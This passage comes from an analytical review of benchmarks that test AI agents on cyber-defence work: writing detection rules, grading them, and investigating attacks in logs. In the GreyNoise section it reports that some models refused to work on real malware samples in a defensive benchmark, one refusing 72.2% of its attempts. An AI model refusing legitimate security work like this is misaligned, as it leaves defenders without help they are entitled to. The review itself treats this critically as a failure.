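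| GPT-5, high | 0.563 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 0.551 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5, low | 0.541 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.1, medium | 0.513 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.1, high | 0.495 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 0.490 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| o3 | 0.471 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
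| GPT-5-Mini | 0.451 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.419 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.1, low | 0.373 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| o4-mini | 0.360 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The paper gives detection quality in weighted points. Dividing these by their weight of 0.65 puts the last column on the same scale as the others.

Agents also earn points for the earlier steps and for partly correct queries, so a total of 0.637 does not mean that 64% of the rules worked. The query and the Sigma rule seem to count in a ratio of 5 to 1.5, as in the `at` run. If so, and if Opus 4.6's Sigma rules averaged about 0.67, as o3's did in the check of the model judge, its queries had an average F1 score of about 0.54. The same calculation gives about 0.33 for o3. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that even the best agent's queries missed many of the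 right rows or returned many wrong ones.

Claude models took the top three places, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to better use of tools. Sonnet 4.5 finished 0.015 ahead of GPT-5 at medium effort because its 0.043 lead on the first four checkpoints outweighed its 0.027 deficit on detection quality. If the models were ranked only by detection quality, Opus 4.6 would still be first, but Sonnet 4.5 would drop to eighth. A security team that cares mainly about the finished rule would therefore choose differently from one that uses the total score.

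Chakraborty and colleagues ran five of the configurations three more times on the 25-task subset. They call these the top five, but they left out Sonnet 4.5 and included GPT-5.1 at medium effort, which is ninth in the table. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.613, Opus 4.5 0.612, GPT-5 0.545, GPT-5.2 0.533 and GPT-5.1 0.482. In another set of three runs, described in Inspect Evals' transparency document, Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average, 0.595. Claude models did best each time, but their order changed.

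The two Opus models and GPT-5.2 each scored exactly 0 on at least one attempt. The paper suggests that Claude takes riskier approaches, which either work well or fail completely. But an agent that writes a useless rule can still earn points for inspecting the right table, so a score of 0 more likely comes from an answer the scorer could not parse.

### Scores since March

Later scores are higher. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reported 72.1% in July 2026 for a system that passes each request to a pool of specialised agents and returns one answer. Sakana calls this a success rate, but CTI-REALM awards partial credit, so it corresponds to a total of 0.721 on the scale used in the table above. According to AgentPedia, a website about AI agents, Sakana's launch chart also shows 68.5 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 67.3 for GPT-5.5.

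The figure for Mythos Preview appears to come from Microsoft. In an update to the benchmark's announcement, Chakraborty and colleagues write that they tested an "early snapshot" of the model, and now give a range of 0.624 to 0.685 for the three best Claude models. The lower figure is Opus 4.5's, so the upper one must be Mythos Preview's. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Tests Mythos to Identify and Mitigate Vulnerabilities* quotes Microsoft executive Ales Holecek calling the improvement over earlier models substantial; the gain over Opus 4.6 was 0.048.

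The released version of Mythos Preview may be better than its score would indicate. The research group Epoch AI says evaluators tested two versions, an early one with cyber abilities very close to GPT-5.5's and a much stronger one from April, which went to the model's first outside users. If Microsoft's snapshot was the early version, that would explain why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are only 1.2 points apart in Sakana's chart.

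The origin of GPT-5.5's score is less clear. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) recommends the model for writing detections, but its text gives no CTI-REALM result. Sakana AI may have run the test itself or taken the number from somebody else. It used some scores reported by the other models' developers for an earlier launch, described in its *Sakana Fugu*.

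These newer scores may not be comparable with the March table. According to the documentation by Chakraborty and colleagues, the March results come from task version 1-A, and by the time Sakana announced its score, version 4-A had been available since June. Sakana does not give the version it used, the number of tasks and runs, or the message limit, and Microsoft's update does not name a version for Mythos Preview. Such details can matter. GPT-5-Mini's published averages range from 0.371 to 0.451 across different task sets and versions, a wider spread than the 0.048 gap between Fugu-Cyber and GPT-5.5.

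Fugu-Cyber also differs from the other entries in being a combined system rather than a single model. According to AgentPedia, Sakana's terms allow the Fugu service to send a request to several outside models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, one after another or in parallel. Fugu-Cyber may therefore use some of the models it is compared with, and may use much more computation on each task. Its score is evidence of what a combined system can do, but provides little evidence about whether any one model has improved.

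### Where the agents gained and lost points

The agents in the March results were good at finding the right data tables. They all scored between 0.78 and 0.88 for data sources, and even o4-mini, which came last overall, scored 0.80. The choice was often easy, since half of the tasks concern Linux machines and only two of the twelve tables record programs and files on those machines. At a company with hundreds of tables, an agent would have more wrong ones to choose from.

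Scores for technique mapping were lower and more varied, from 0.21 to 0.62. The paper's text names Opus 4.5 as the best at this step, with 0.56, but its table lists 0.62 for GPT-5.1 at medium effort. At the same effort, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.37 for mapping but wrote much better detections than GPT-5.1. An agent, like a good analyst, can evidently write a decent query without choosing the label in the answer key.

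Scores for query execution varied most, from 0.02 for GPT-4.1 to 0.92 for Opus 4.5. Since any two successful queries earn the point, the score measures persistence more than skill. Chakraborty and colleagues think query execution explains a large part of Claude's advantage. The results give limited support to the plausible idea that an agent writes better rules if it keeps testing them. GPT-5 at low effort earned the point in only 22% of tasks, yet its detections were on average as good as Opus 4.5's.

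The CTI-REALM paper calls query execution the most discriminating checkpoint, while the benchmark's documentation says it is detection quality. Both can be right. Query execution has the widest range on its own scale, but its weight is 0.05, so it can change the total score by only a few hundredths. Detection quality accounts for 0.179 of the 0.277-point gap between Opus 4.6 and o4-mini, or about 65%.

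The platform made a large difference too. Across all 16 configurations, the average total score was 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on Kubernetes and 0.282 in the cloud. Without the eight cloud tasks, the overall average would have been about 0.56 instead of 0.51.

The agents' average score of 0.282 on cloud tasks may overstate how well they detected attacks, because the first four checkpoints are worth up to 0.35. Agents earned an average of 0.225 from those checkpoints over the whole benchmark. If they did as well on the cloud tasks, only 0.057 of their score came from the detection itself. That is a quality score of about 0.09, compared with 0.44 over all tasks. The agents probably did somewhat worse on the early steps of the cloud tasks too, so the true quality score may be higher.

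Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the low cloud scores to the need to connect events from several logs. That is plausible, but all the cloud tasks are hard, so the long attack sequences may matter more than the platform itself. The scorer may also account for some of the loss, if it penalises queries that join two events. Someone would have to read the failed queries to find out how much.

### Do agents need the threat reports?

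Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether agents use threat reports or could manage with what they already know. When they removed the two tools for finding and opening reports, the total scores of the five configurations from the repeated runs fell by 0.077 to 0.150. They conclude that threat intelligence is "essential for producing high-quality detections".

Most of that fall was automatic, because an agent without reports gets no points for report analysis. Opus 4.6 normally scores about 0.82 on this checkpoint, which has a weight of 0.125, so losing those points lowers its total score by about 0.10. Its total fell by only 0.077, so it did slightly better on the rest of the task without the reports.

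The paper gives the change at each of the other checkpoints, so readers can separate the automatic loss from the rest. In the table, positive numbers are weighted points lost without the reports, and negative numbers are weighted points gained.

| Model | Total loss | Report analysis | Mapping, data sources and query execution | Detection quality | Loss apart from report analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
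| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.077 | 0.102 | −0.032 | 0.007 | −0.025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.150 | 0.110 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| GPT-5, medium | 0.134 | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 0.078 | 0.076 | −0.011 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.1, medium | 0.117 | 0.095 | −0.004 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

On average, the models lost 0.111 points, of which 0.094 came from the report-analysis checkpoint. About 85% of the loss therefore reflects the scoring rule rather than the agents' work. Excluding that checkpoint, the models lost 0.017 points on average, though Opus 4.6 gained and GPT-5.2 barely changed.

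Detection quality, the part of the result that matters to a security team, fell for all five models, by 0.01 to 0.07 before weighting. The largest drops were 0.06 for Opus 4.5 and 0.07 for GPT-5. The reports made almost no difference for Opus 4.6, which wrote the best detections in the March table.

Technique mapping improved by 0.05 to 0.17 for every model without the reports. Besides the extra ATT&CK searches, one reason may be that a report usually describes a whole attack while the task covers only part of one, so the report can lead an agent towards techniques that are not in the answer key.

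The wording of the tasks may help explain why the effect on detections is small. In the `at` task, the agent must look for "shell commands piped to at", so it already has the program and the trace. The cloud task about restricted units likewise describes both steps of the attack in order. Somebody has already read the report and picked out what matters, which is much of the work that threat intelligence normally requires. The report might matter far more with a vaguer request, such as "check whether this group has been in our network".

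The agents in this test still received the usual instruction to find a relevant report. Some may have wasted messages looking for a tool they no longer had, so even the small remaining benefit could be an overestimate.

The paper's conclusion gives another figure for the benefit of the tools, 0.019 to 0.038 points, which matches neither the fall in the totals nor any of the columns above. These numbers are a quarter of 0.077 and 0.150, after rounding, so they may be left over from a calculation on a different scale. The benchmark's documentation repeats the range of 0.077 to 0.150.

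The experiment therefore supports only the claim that access to the original report helps some agents write slightly better detections when the task already describes the attacker's behaviour. It does not show whether agents need the reports in general, because the wording of the tasks supplies much of what a report would have told them.

### Written guidance for a smaller model

Guidance on how to do the work had a clearer effect. The team gave GPT-5-Mini the benchmark's three files of expert advice, which includes starting with the threat reports, checking a table's column names before writing a query, and broadening the filters if a query returns nothing.

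On the 25-task set, GPT-5-Mini scored 0.371 without the files and 0.432 with them. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 0.556 without them, so the guidance closed 33% of the gap:

(0.432 − 0.371) / (0.556 − 0.371) ≈ 0.33

The technique mapping score doubled from 0.22 to 0.44, which Microsoft's announcement describes as the main source of the improvement. No other checkpoint changed as much on its own scale, but mapping has a weight of only 0.075.

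| Checkpoint | Without guidance | With guidance | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report analysis | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Technique mapping | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.017 |
| Data sources | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.008 |
| Query execution | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Detection quality | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.036 |

Better detections thus contributed more than half of the gain, and better mapping contributed a little over a quarter. Part of the improvement in mapping may come from a reminder. The guidance tells the agent to look up ATT&CK technique numbers and names the tool for it, while the ordinary instructions do not mention ATT&CK. A model that had been skipping the lookup could earn points without learning anything about attackers.

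Query execution did not change. Chakraborty and colleagues infer that query construction is an inherent ability of a model and that GPT-5's remaining advantage lies in refining its queries. The first inference is too strong, because the checkpoint records only whether the agent ran two successful queries, and GPT-5-Mini might do that more often if the instructions required it. Its better detection score suggests that the guidance may have improved its queries. The Sigma rules could account for the whole gain only if their average mark had risen by about 0.24, assuming the same 5 to 1.5 split.

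The second inference conflicts with another result from the same experiment. GPT-5 at low effort scored 0.20 for query execution, not far above GPT-5-Mini's 0.12. But it scored 0.51 for detection quality, compared with 0.35 for GPT-5-Mini with guidance. The larger model wrote much better detections without testing its queries much more often. It may know KQL better, or choose better conditions on the first attempt.

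GPT-5 did not receive the same files. If it also improved with guidance, the gap between the two models would shrink by less than a third, or not at all. The comparison is still useful to a security team that wants a cheaper model, because three short files are easy to write and the gain is almost as large as the difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 in the March table.

### Does more reasoning help?

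Medium reasoning effort beat high effort in all three generations of GPT-5. The paper suggests that models with more time to think may second-guess queries that already work.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Tokens per task, medium | Tokens per task, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.541 | 0.572 | 0.563 | 337,000 | 403,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.373 | 0.513 | 0.495 | 257,000 | 444,000 |
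| GPT-5.2 | 0.490 | 0.572 | 0.551 | 375,000 | 539,000 |

The evidence that high effort lowers scores is weak. Medium effort beat high by only 0.009, 0.019 and 0.020, and each score comes from a single run through the tasks. If the two settings were equally good, medium would still win all three comparisons about one time in eight. In the memory study, GPT-5 again scored higher at medium effort (0.556) than at high (0.535). But in the runs that Inspect Evals describes, GPT-5 scored 0.574 at high effort, about the same as the paper's figure for medium.

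If high effort does hurt performance, the cause could be overthinking, but it could also be the limit of 70 messages. GPT-5.2 took an average of 35 steps per task at high effort and 31 at medium, and an agent that investigates for longer is more likely to reach the limit before it submits an answer. A test with a higher limit could show whether that happened.

The evidence against low effort is stronger. Moving from low to medium effort raised GPT-5.1's score by 0.140 and GPT-5.2's by 0.082, and both models' detections improved. GPT-5 gained 0.031, all of it on the earlier checkpoints, and its detections were equally good at both settings. High effort also beat low effort for all three models in the March table. On ExCyTIn-Bench, Microsoft's test of agents that investigate intrusions, GPT-5 likewise scored higher at high effort (56.2%) than at low (37.5%), according to SC Media.

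Chakraborty and colleagues also cite the low scores of o3 and o4-mini, which they call dedicated reasoning models, as a sign that long reasoning does not help much with this work. Both models are older than the GPT-5 models, which also reason before answering. GPT-4.1, the only model in the table that does not reason first, scored lower than o3 and higher than o4-mini, so these results do not show whether long reasoning helps much.

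Reasoning effort has a clearer effect on token use than on quality. At high effort, the models used 20% to 73% more tokens than at medium, but none of the three scores rose. The paper recommends GPT-5 at low effort where cost matters most. At that setting, GPT-5 used about 179,000 tokens per task, 38% as many as Opus 4.6, and reached 85% of Opus 4.6's total score. Prices per token differ between companies, so the saving in money may be larger or smaller than the saving in tokens.

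## How can a test tell a good rule from one that only fits the sample?

Suppose malware reaches a company as a file called `invoice_0412.js`. An agent that has seen only this infection writes a rule for the file name. The rule finds the attack and nothing else in the recorded logs, so its precision and recall are both 1. The next day the attacker sends `invoice_0413.js`, and the rule misses it. Another agent writes a rule for any script that starts from the downloads folder. This rule catches both files, but if employees run 300 harmless scripts a day from that folder, it also raises 300 daily false alarms.

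The file-name rule is overfitted because it depends on a detail of the sample that may not recur. The folder rule is too broad. Both rules may score perfectly on a test with one recorded attack and little harmless activity that resembles it. The benchmark by Chakraborty and colleagues has some of this weakness, because it checks the rows a query returns against field patterns on the same logs the agent used to write the query. A stricter test needs attack variants that the agent has not seen and harmless activity that looks like the attack.

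### Hidden variants and harmless copies

GreyNoise's *AI Cyber Index*, which the security company launched in November 2026, consists of 145 problems based on recorded attacks. Two of its three tasks are to write detection rules, either for Suricata, a program that checks network traffic, or in YARA, a format for rules that recognise files by their contents.

| Task | What the model gets | What it must produce | Problems | Weight |
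|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network detection | One malicious session | A Suricata rule for the exploit | 51 | 55% |
| File detection | One malicious file | A YARA rule for the malware family | 63 | 30% |
| Attack forensics | An alert and the recorded data | The chain of events behind the alert | 31 | 15% |

GreyNoise gives network detection the most weight because it has tested and validated those problems most thoroughly. It gives forensics the least weight because it is the simplest task and most models do well on it.

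For each rule-writing problem, GreyNoise holds back other forms of the same attack. In the network task, these are the same exploit sent to a different path, with different headers or in a different structure. In the file task, they are other builds of the same malware. The model's rule earns points for each held-out form it catches. It loses points if it also matches anything in the false-positive corpus, a collection of unrelated data, or matches the "benign twin", a copy of the attack with the malicious content swapped out. Each problem also has a reference answer that earns full marks, which proves a solution exists.

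An invented example shows what each part is for. A router has a web page, `/ping.cgi`, where an administrator can enter an address to test a connection. An attacker adds a semicolon and a command that downloads malware with `wget` after the address, and the router runs the command.

| What the rule looks for | Held-out forms | Benign twin | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's whole request, word for word | Missed | Silent | Silent |
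| The path `/ping.cgi` | Missed if the path differs | False alarm | Mostly silent |
| Any web request containing `wget` | Caught | Silent | False alarms |
| A command after the semicolon in the address field | Caught | Silent | Silent |

All four rules catch the original sample. The `wget` rule fails only because GreyNoise deliberately included other attacks in the false-positive corpus. An alert on one of those attacks might still be useful to a defender, but it would identify the wrong exploit, and a company that blocks traffic automatically needs to know what its rules match.

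Some overfitted rules may still pass the test on held-out network forms, which GreyNoise describes as the same malicious payload delivered in a different way. If the payload always contains the address of the attacker's server, a rule that matches only that address would catch every form without false alarms, but it would stop working as soon as the attacker changed servers. GreyNoise does not say whether it varies such details. Whoever wrote the reference answers may also have known the held-out forms, whereas a model with a single sample has to guess which parts will change.

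In the forensics task, the model queries recorded data to trace suspicious outgoing traffic back to the process, the file, the attacker's address and the vulnerability. The data include failed attacks and planted decoys, and the model loses points for naming a decoy.

The index tests whether models can turn evidence into a working rule. It does not test the earlier step of understanding threat intelligence, because the models start from a sample or an alert rather than a written report. GreyNoise also sells threat data and blocklists, and the ground truth comes from the labelled data behind those products. The company therefore has an interest in publicity for its data, but no obvious reason to favour one model over another.

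### Scores and refusals

GreyNoise tested 46 models, running each at least three times on every problem. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best network-rule score, 75.9%, and Grok 4.5 had the best file-rule score, 58.4%. These scores are shares of the available points, so they include partial credit for rules that caught only some of the variants.

A high score on one task did not guarantee a high score on another. Beam 1.0 scored 92.5% on forensics and 8.3% on network rules, while GPT-5.4 scored 4.6% on forensics and 70.3% on network rules. Under the index's weights, Beam 1.0 could not score more than about 36% overall even if it matched the best file-rule score. A team that wants help only with forensics should therefore use the forensics score instead of the overall score.

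This seems to conflict with Berriche and colleagues' finding that a single factor explained nearly all the variation between models, but GreyNoise's examples are two extreme cases, and GreyNoise gives no correlation across all 46 models. GPT-5.4's 4.6% is also suspiciously low for a task that most models do well on. The model may have had trouble with the query tool or the answer format, in which case its score would be a poor measure of how well it understood the evidence.

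The ranking depends heavily on how refusals are scored. The problems contain real malware, and some models from Anthropic and Google refused to work on them. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest raw score, 74.2%. It answered every network problem but refused in 52.4% of its attempts at file problems. When each refusal counts as zero, its score drops to 63.9%, and Grok 4.5, which refused nothing, comes first.

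| Model | Score with refusals counted as zero | Share of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 71.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.0% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67.9% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.7% | 94% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.9% | 91% |
| MiniMax M3 | 64.7% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.9% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 21.9% | 31% |

Claude Fable 5.1 refused 72.2% of all its attempts and 90.8% of its attempts at network problems, where Opus 5.5 refused none. Fable 5.1's score of 21.9% therefore mainly reflects its safeguards. Google's Gemini 4 Argon refused 16.7% of its attempts.

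GreyNoise puts Opus 5.5's overall refusal rate at 16.5%. That figure probably uses the index's weights (0.30 × 52.4% ≈ 15.7%, plus a few refusals in forensics), because if every problem had the same number of attempts, refusals on file problems alone would make up 23% of all attempts. If it does, the drop from 74.2% to 63.9% implies that Opus 5.5 earned roughly 60% to 66% of the points on the file problems it attempted. That would be higher than Grok 4.5's 58.4%, although the files Opus 5.5 attempted may have been easier.

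For a security team that has to use a model as sold, a refusal is a failure like any other. The raw score better indicates what a model could do with different safeguards, which a provider can change without retraining the model.

Counting refusals as zero also affects which models GreyNoise calls "capable", meaning that they reach at least 90% of the top score. With refusals counted as zero, the threshold is 64.5%, and the first seven models in the table pass. MiniMax M3 is the only open-weight model among them, and Claude Haiku 5.5 was the cheapest and fastest, at 2 cents per problem and 44 seconds per attempt. On raw scores, Opus 5.5's 74.2% would raise the threshold to 66.8%, and GPT-6.1 Sol and MiniMax M3 would lose the label, although neither refused anything.

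### A comparison with human-written rules

A generated rule can also be compared with one that an expert wrote for the same threat. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, by Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), does this for ADÉ, the agent that writes email rules at their own company, Sublime Security. They removed one human-written rule at a time from ADÉ's knowledge base, gave the agent a single malicious email that the rule would have caught, and asked it to write a new rule. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails submitted to the company over 14 days and labelled the relevant emails by hand. They list 18 held-out rules and give results for 11.

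Their accuracy score is the average of two shares:

score = ½ × (malicious emails found / all emails flagged + malicious emails that no other rule found / all emails flagged)

The table shows five of the 11 comparisons, with the human rule's figure first in each cell. The totals in the last row count an email once for each rule that found it.

| Threat | Malicious emails found (human / ADÉ) | False alarms (human / ADÉ) | Score (human / ADÉ) |
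|---|---|---|---|
| PDF asking the victim to call a number | 756 / 31 | 9 / 0 | 0.982 / 0.871 |
| Script hidden in an SVG image | 276 / 239 | 0 / 0 | 0.996 / 0.998 |
| Business fraud with a false reply address | 1,557 / 35 | 1 / 0 | 0.754 / 0.557 |
| Impersonation of Coinbase | 33 / 116 | 2 / 16 | 0.914 / 0.723 |
| Fake voicemail notice | 304 / 6 | 40 / 0 | 0.826 / 0.917 |
| All 11 rules | 3,345 / 740 | 66 / 16 | average 0.863 / 0.828 |

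ADÉ's rules found 22% as many malicious emails as the human-written ones. Sublime Security calls ADÉ's rules "surgical" and credits them with near-perfect precision. Ten of the 11 raised no false alarms, but the Coinbase rule raised 16. Overall, 98% of the emails ADÉ's rules flagged were malicious, the same share as for the human-written rules.

The average scores are close because the formula leaves out recall. On fake voicemail notices, ADÉ's rule found 6 malicious emails and scored higher than a human rule that found 304. On Coinbase, ADÉ found 75 malicious emails that no other rule caught, compared with 31 for the human rule, but scored lower because it also flagged more emails that were harmless or already covered. Training an agent on this score might teach it to write very narrow rules. Bertiger and colleagues could not measure recall without knowing the total number of malicious emails,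 but they could have reported how many of the malicious emails found by the human rule each ADÉ rule also caught, which would have shown which rules were narrow.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ADÉ, as Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge. The human experts wrote their rules for a broad kind of behaviour after seeing many examples of it, while ADÉ had one email and no instruction about how broad its rule should be. The paper prints both rules for the script hidden in an image, and ADÉ's requires the attached file to contain the recipient's address. This is a sensible clue because attackers use the address to personalise a fake page, but the rule would miss a variant without it.

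The team also estimated how easily an attacker could evade each rule. A program reads the rule, gives rewards (R) for conditions on behaviour or approximate matches, and gives penalties (P) for exact matches on things like domains and hashes. It then calculates brittleness on a scale from 0 to 100:

B = 100 / (1 + e^(k(R/P − x₀)))

The constants k and x₀ set how steeply the score changes and where its midpoint lies. ADÉ's rules averaged 69.1 and the human rules 68.8, which the team takes as a sign of comparable quality. But for the PDF scam, ADÉ's rule scored 69.8 and found 31 malicious emails, while the human rule scored 68.3 and found 756. The score evidently does not predict how many variants a rule will catch, and Sublime Security acknowledges that it has not tested the rules against real attempts at evasion. It is also unclear whether a higher score is better. The paper calls the scores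 brittleness, so lower would be better, but the company's article treats anything above 68 on a robustness scale as a sign of a durable rule.

Cost was modest. ADÉ needed one to three attempts to produce a rule with valid syntax, at $1.51 to $5.13 per rule.

### Four ways to grade a rule

Valid syntax is the easiest property to check, but a rule with valid syntax can still be poor. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and Bardhi (2026) asked ten experts to assess network rules written by language models. The rules were syntactically correct, but the experts found them only partly deployable because they were not specific enough, and 12% of cases contained invented or faulty logic. Researchers use four main methods to test more than syntax.

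| Fault | Text similarity | Model judge | Running it on recorded data | Running it on unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule never fires | Often missed | Sometimes missed | Found | Found |
| It fits only the sample | Often missed | Sometimes missed | Missed | Found if a variant changes that detail |
| It is too broad | Often missed | Sometimes missed | Found if the data contain harmless lookalikes | Found only if the test also has harmless lookalikes |

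Text similarity measures score a generated rule by how closely it matches an expert's. BERTScore, a common one, uses a language model to compare the meanings of the words in the two rules. But a Suricata rule uses an arrow to show the direction of traffic, and if a model swaps the source and destination, the rule may never fire even though its text is nearly identical to the expert's. These measures can also give a low score to a good rule that detects the same malware by a different trace.

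*RuleAutoPilot* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which describes a system that writes Suricata rules from recorded malware traffic, criticises several projects for scoring rules with BERTScore or a model judge instead of running them. These projects include *GenTI* (2026), which generates rules for unseen attacks, and *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (2026), which covers several rule languages.

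Comparing ATT&CK labels is a similarly weak test. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) counts a Sigma rule as partial coverage if it shares at least one ATT&CK technique with a reference rule. A rule that matches every use of `at` and a rule that matches only commands piped into `at` share T1053.002, but the first raises far more alarms. The paper also has a stricter category for rules with equivalent logic.

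A language model can judge a rule by reasoning about what it would do. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that Amazon Web Services uses for rules against web attacks. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimates how likely a rule is to miss malicious requests and how likely it is to target something that merely accompanies the attack. For a randomly chosen pair of one good and one bad rule, the judge scored the good one higher about 75% of the time. The team counted a rule as good if more than 70% of the internet addresses it matched in real traffic had a bad reputation. This criterion checks for false alarms, so the result provides little evidence about whether the judge can identify rules that miss attacks.

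In a trial with 50 vulnerabilities, adding the judge cut false positives by 67% without reducing the number of good rules. The model that wrote the rules also received the judge's comments, so part of the gain may come from this feedback rather than from filtering. Garg and colleagues compared the judge's reasoning with experts' on nine rules and found that it matched on six and was overconfident on the other three. The judge and the rule writer belong to the same model family, which may make the judge lenient. Tests on real traffic take a lot of computation, so the team uses the judge to filter out weak rules first. Security engineers then review the rules that pass every automated check.

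Running a rule on recorded data reveals faults that are hard to see in its text. Ur Rehman and colleagues ran rules on 1,296 recordings of malware traffic. They measured how closely the alarms matched those of ET Open, a public set of expert rules, and let a model repair rules that failed a check.

| Checks in use | F1 against expert rules | Harmless recordings that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
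| None | 0.443 | 0.091% |
| Syntax | 0.456 | 0.091% |
| Syntax and the original malware | 0.537 | 0.128% |
| Syntax, the original malware and harmless traffic | 0.539 | 0.006% |

The malware check produced most of the gain in F1, but it also raised false alarms until the team added harmless traffic. A test that measured only caught attacks would have missed the rise in false alarms.

Even with recorded data, an average can hide many alarms. On 200 recordings, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, had an average precision of 0.536, and *RuleAutoPilot*'s system, running a smaller open model, had 0.523. But Claude Code's rules flagged 10.99 times as many connections as the expert rules in ET Open, compared with 1.17 times for the other system. Precision was averaged over recordings, so a huge number of alarms in a few recordings hardly lowered it. Calculated over all flagged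 connections together, Claude Code's precision could be at most 1/10.99, or about 9%. Some of the extra alarms may have been justified, because the scoring assumes that a connection is harmless if ET Open does not flag it.

The team tested for overfitting by running each rule on other samples of the same malware family. The generated rules had an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the expert rules. The expert rules' recall was only 0.60, so a generated rule that misses some variants is not necessarily worse than what defenders already use. Earlier, *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025) used two packages from each group of malicious software to write YARA rules and the rest of the group to test them.

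The test on unseen variants is the strongest of the four, but it covers only changes that attackers have already made or testers have thought of. Ur Rehman and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who study the generated rules and change their traffic to avoid them. The number of false alarms also depends on the harmless data in the test. Because real attacks are rare, a rule that looks precise in the test may produce mostly false alarms in daily use.

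## Can agents find the evidence of an attack in logs by themselves?

After a detection rule raises an alarm, analysts search the logs, following one clue to the next, to find out whether an attack took place, how the intruder got in and what else they reached. Several benchmarks test whether agents can do the same, and the best scores range from about 4% to 80% or more. The benchmarks differ most in how much the agent knows at the start. It may have a precise question, a single alert, a few doubtful leads or almost nothing besides the logs.

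### A precise question

In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) re-enacted eight real attacks in the systems of Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used to demonstrate security products. The attacks included a ransomware campaign and a takeover of business email accounts. They collected the logs, along with simulated harmless activity, in 57 tables. They then generated 7,542 questions about the logs and used 589 for testing.

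The questions come from graphs of the alerts that security software raised during the attacks. Each graph links the alerts to the things they mention, such as accounts, files and machines. Suppose one alert is for a user opening a malicious file on a laptop, and another is for the same laptop logging in to a server with a stolen account. A language model writes a question that describes the first alert, names the user and the file, and asks for the stolen account. To answer it, the agent has to trace the file to the laptop and the laptop to the account.

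The graph also allows partial credit. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer that includes the finding one step before the end earns 0.4, the finding before that earns 0.16, and so on. An agent that named only the laptop would get 0.4. GPT-4o judges whether an answer matches the key.

The agents searched the logs in SQL, a database language, and had to work out the structure of the tables themselves. With up to 25 steps per question, Claude Opus 4.5 scored an average of 0.606, GPT-5.1 0.582, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.487 and GPT-4o 0.293. These averages include partial credit, so Opus 4.5 answered at most 60.6% of the questions correctly, and probably fewer.

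Wu and colleagues also varied the logs that GPT-4o could search. It could see the alerts, the raw logs or both, for one incident or for the whole 44 days.

| Logs available | One incident | All 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and raw logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

GPT-4o did much better when it had only the alerts, because the questions come from the alert tables and the raw logs are mostly a distraction. The benchmark therefore partly tests whether an agent can navigate alerts that other software has already raised. Investigating an attack that no detector flagged would be closer to the second row. The longer period made little difference when both kinds of log were available, which the team explains by noting that the questions often mention a time the agent can use to decide where to look.

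Opus 4.5 dates from late 2025, so current models may well do better. *CT0* (2026) covers only 84 of the questions, with six queries for each and no partial credit, so its newer result is not comparable. One configuration answered 26 of the 84 correctly (31%).

### One alert, or the files from one incident

An analyst rarely gets a question as specific as "which account?". In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tried to make their questions less revealing. Their benchmark, SIABench, has 25 incidents with 229 questions, taken from websites that train junior analysts, and 135 separate alerts that the agent must classify as real or false. For each incident, the agent gets files such as recorded network traffic, a copy of a computer's memory or a suspicious email. It works at a command line with forensic programs and can install others.

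The team took the answers from the exercises' published solutions, which may also be in the models' training data. It therefore reworded the descriptions, removed company names and renamed files such as `steal.pcap` to `capture.pcap`. It also rewrote questions that gave too much away. Instead of asking for the attacker's two IP addresses, it asked whether any addresses that contacted the server looked suspicious. In another question, it asked whether there was evidence of port scanning, in which an attacker checks what services a machine offers, before asking who did it. That wording still tells the agent to look for port scanning, and "yes" is a good guess because every exercise contains a real attack.

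Jajodia and colleagues tested eleven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did much better than older models, especially on the more complex tasks, but still had much room to improve. The team confirmed its findings on exercises published after the models' training ended.

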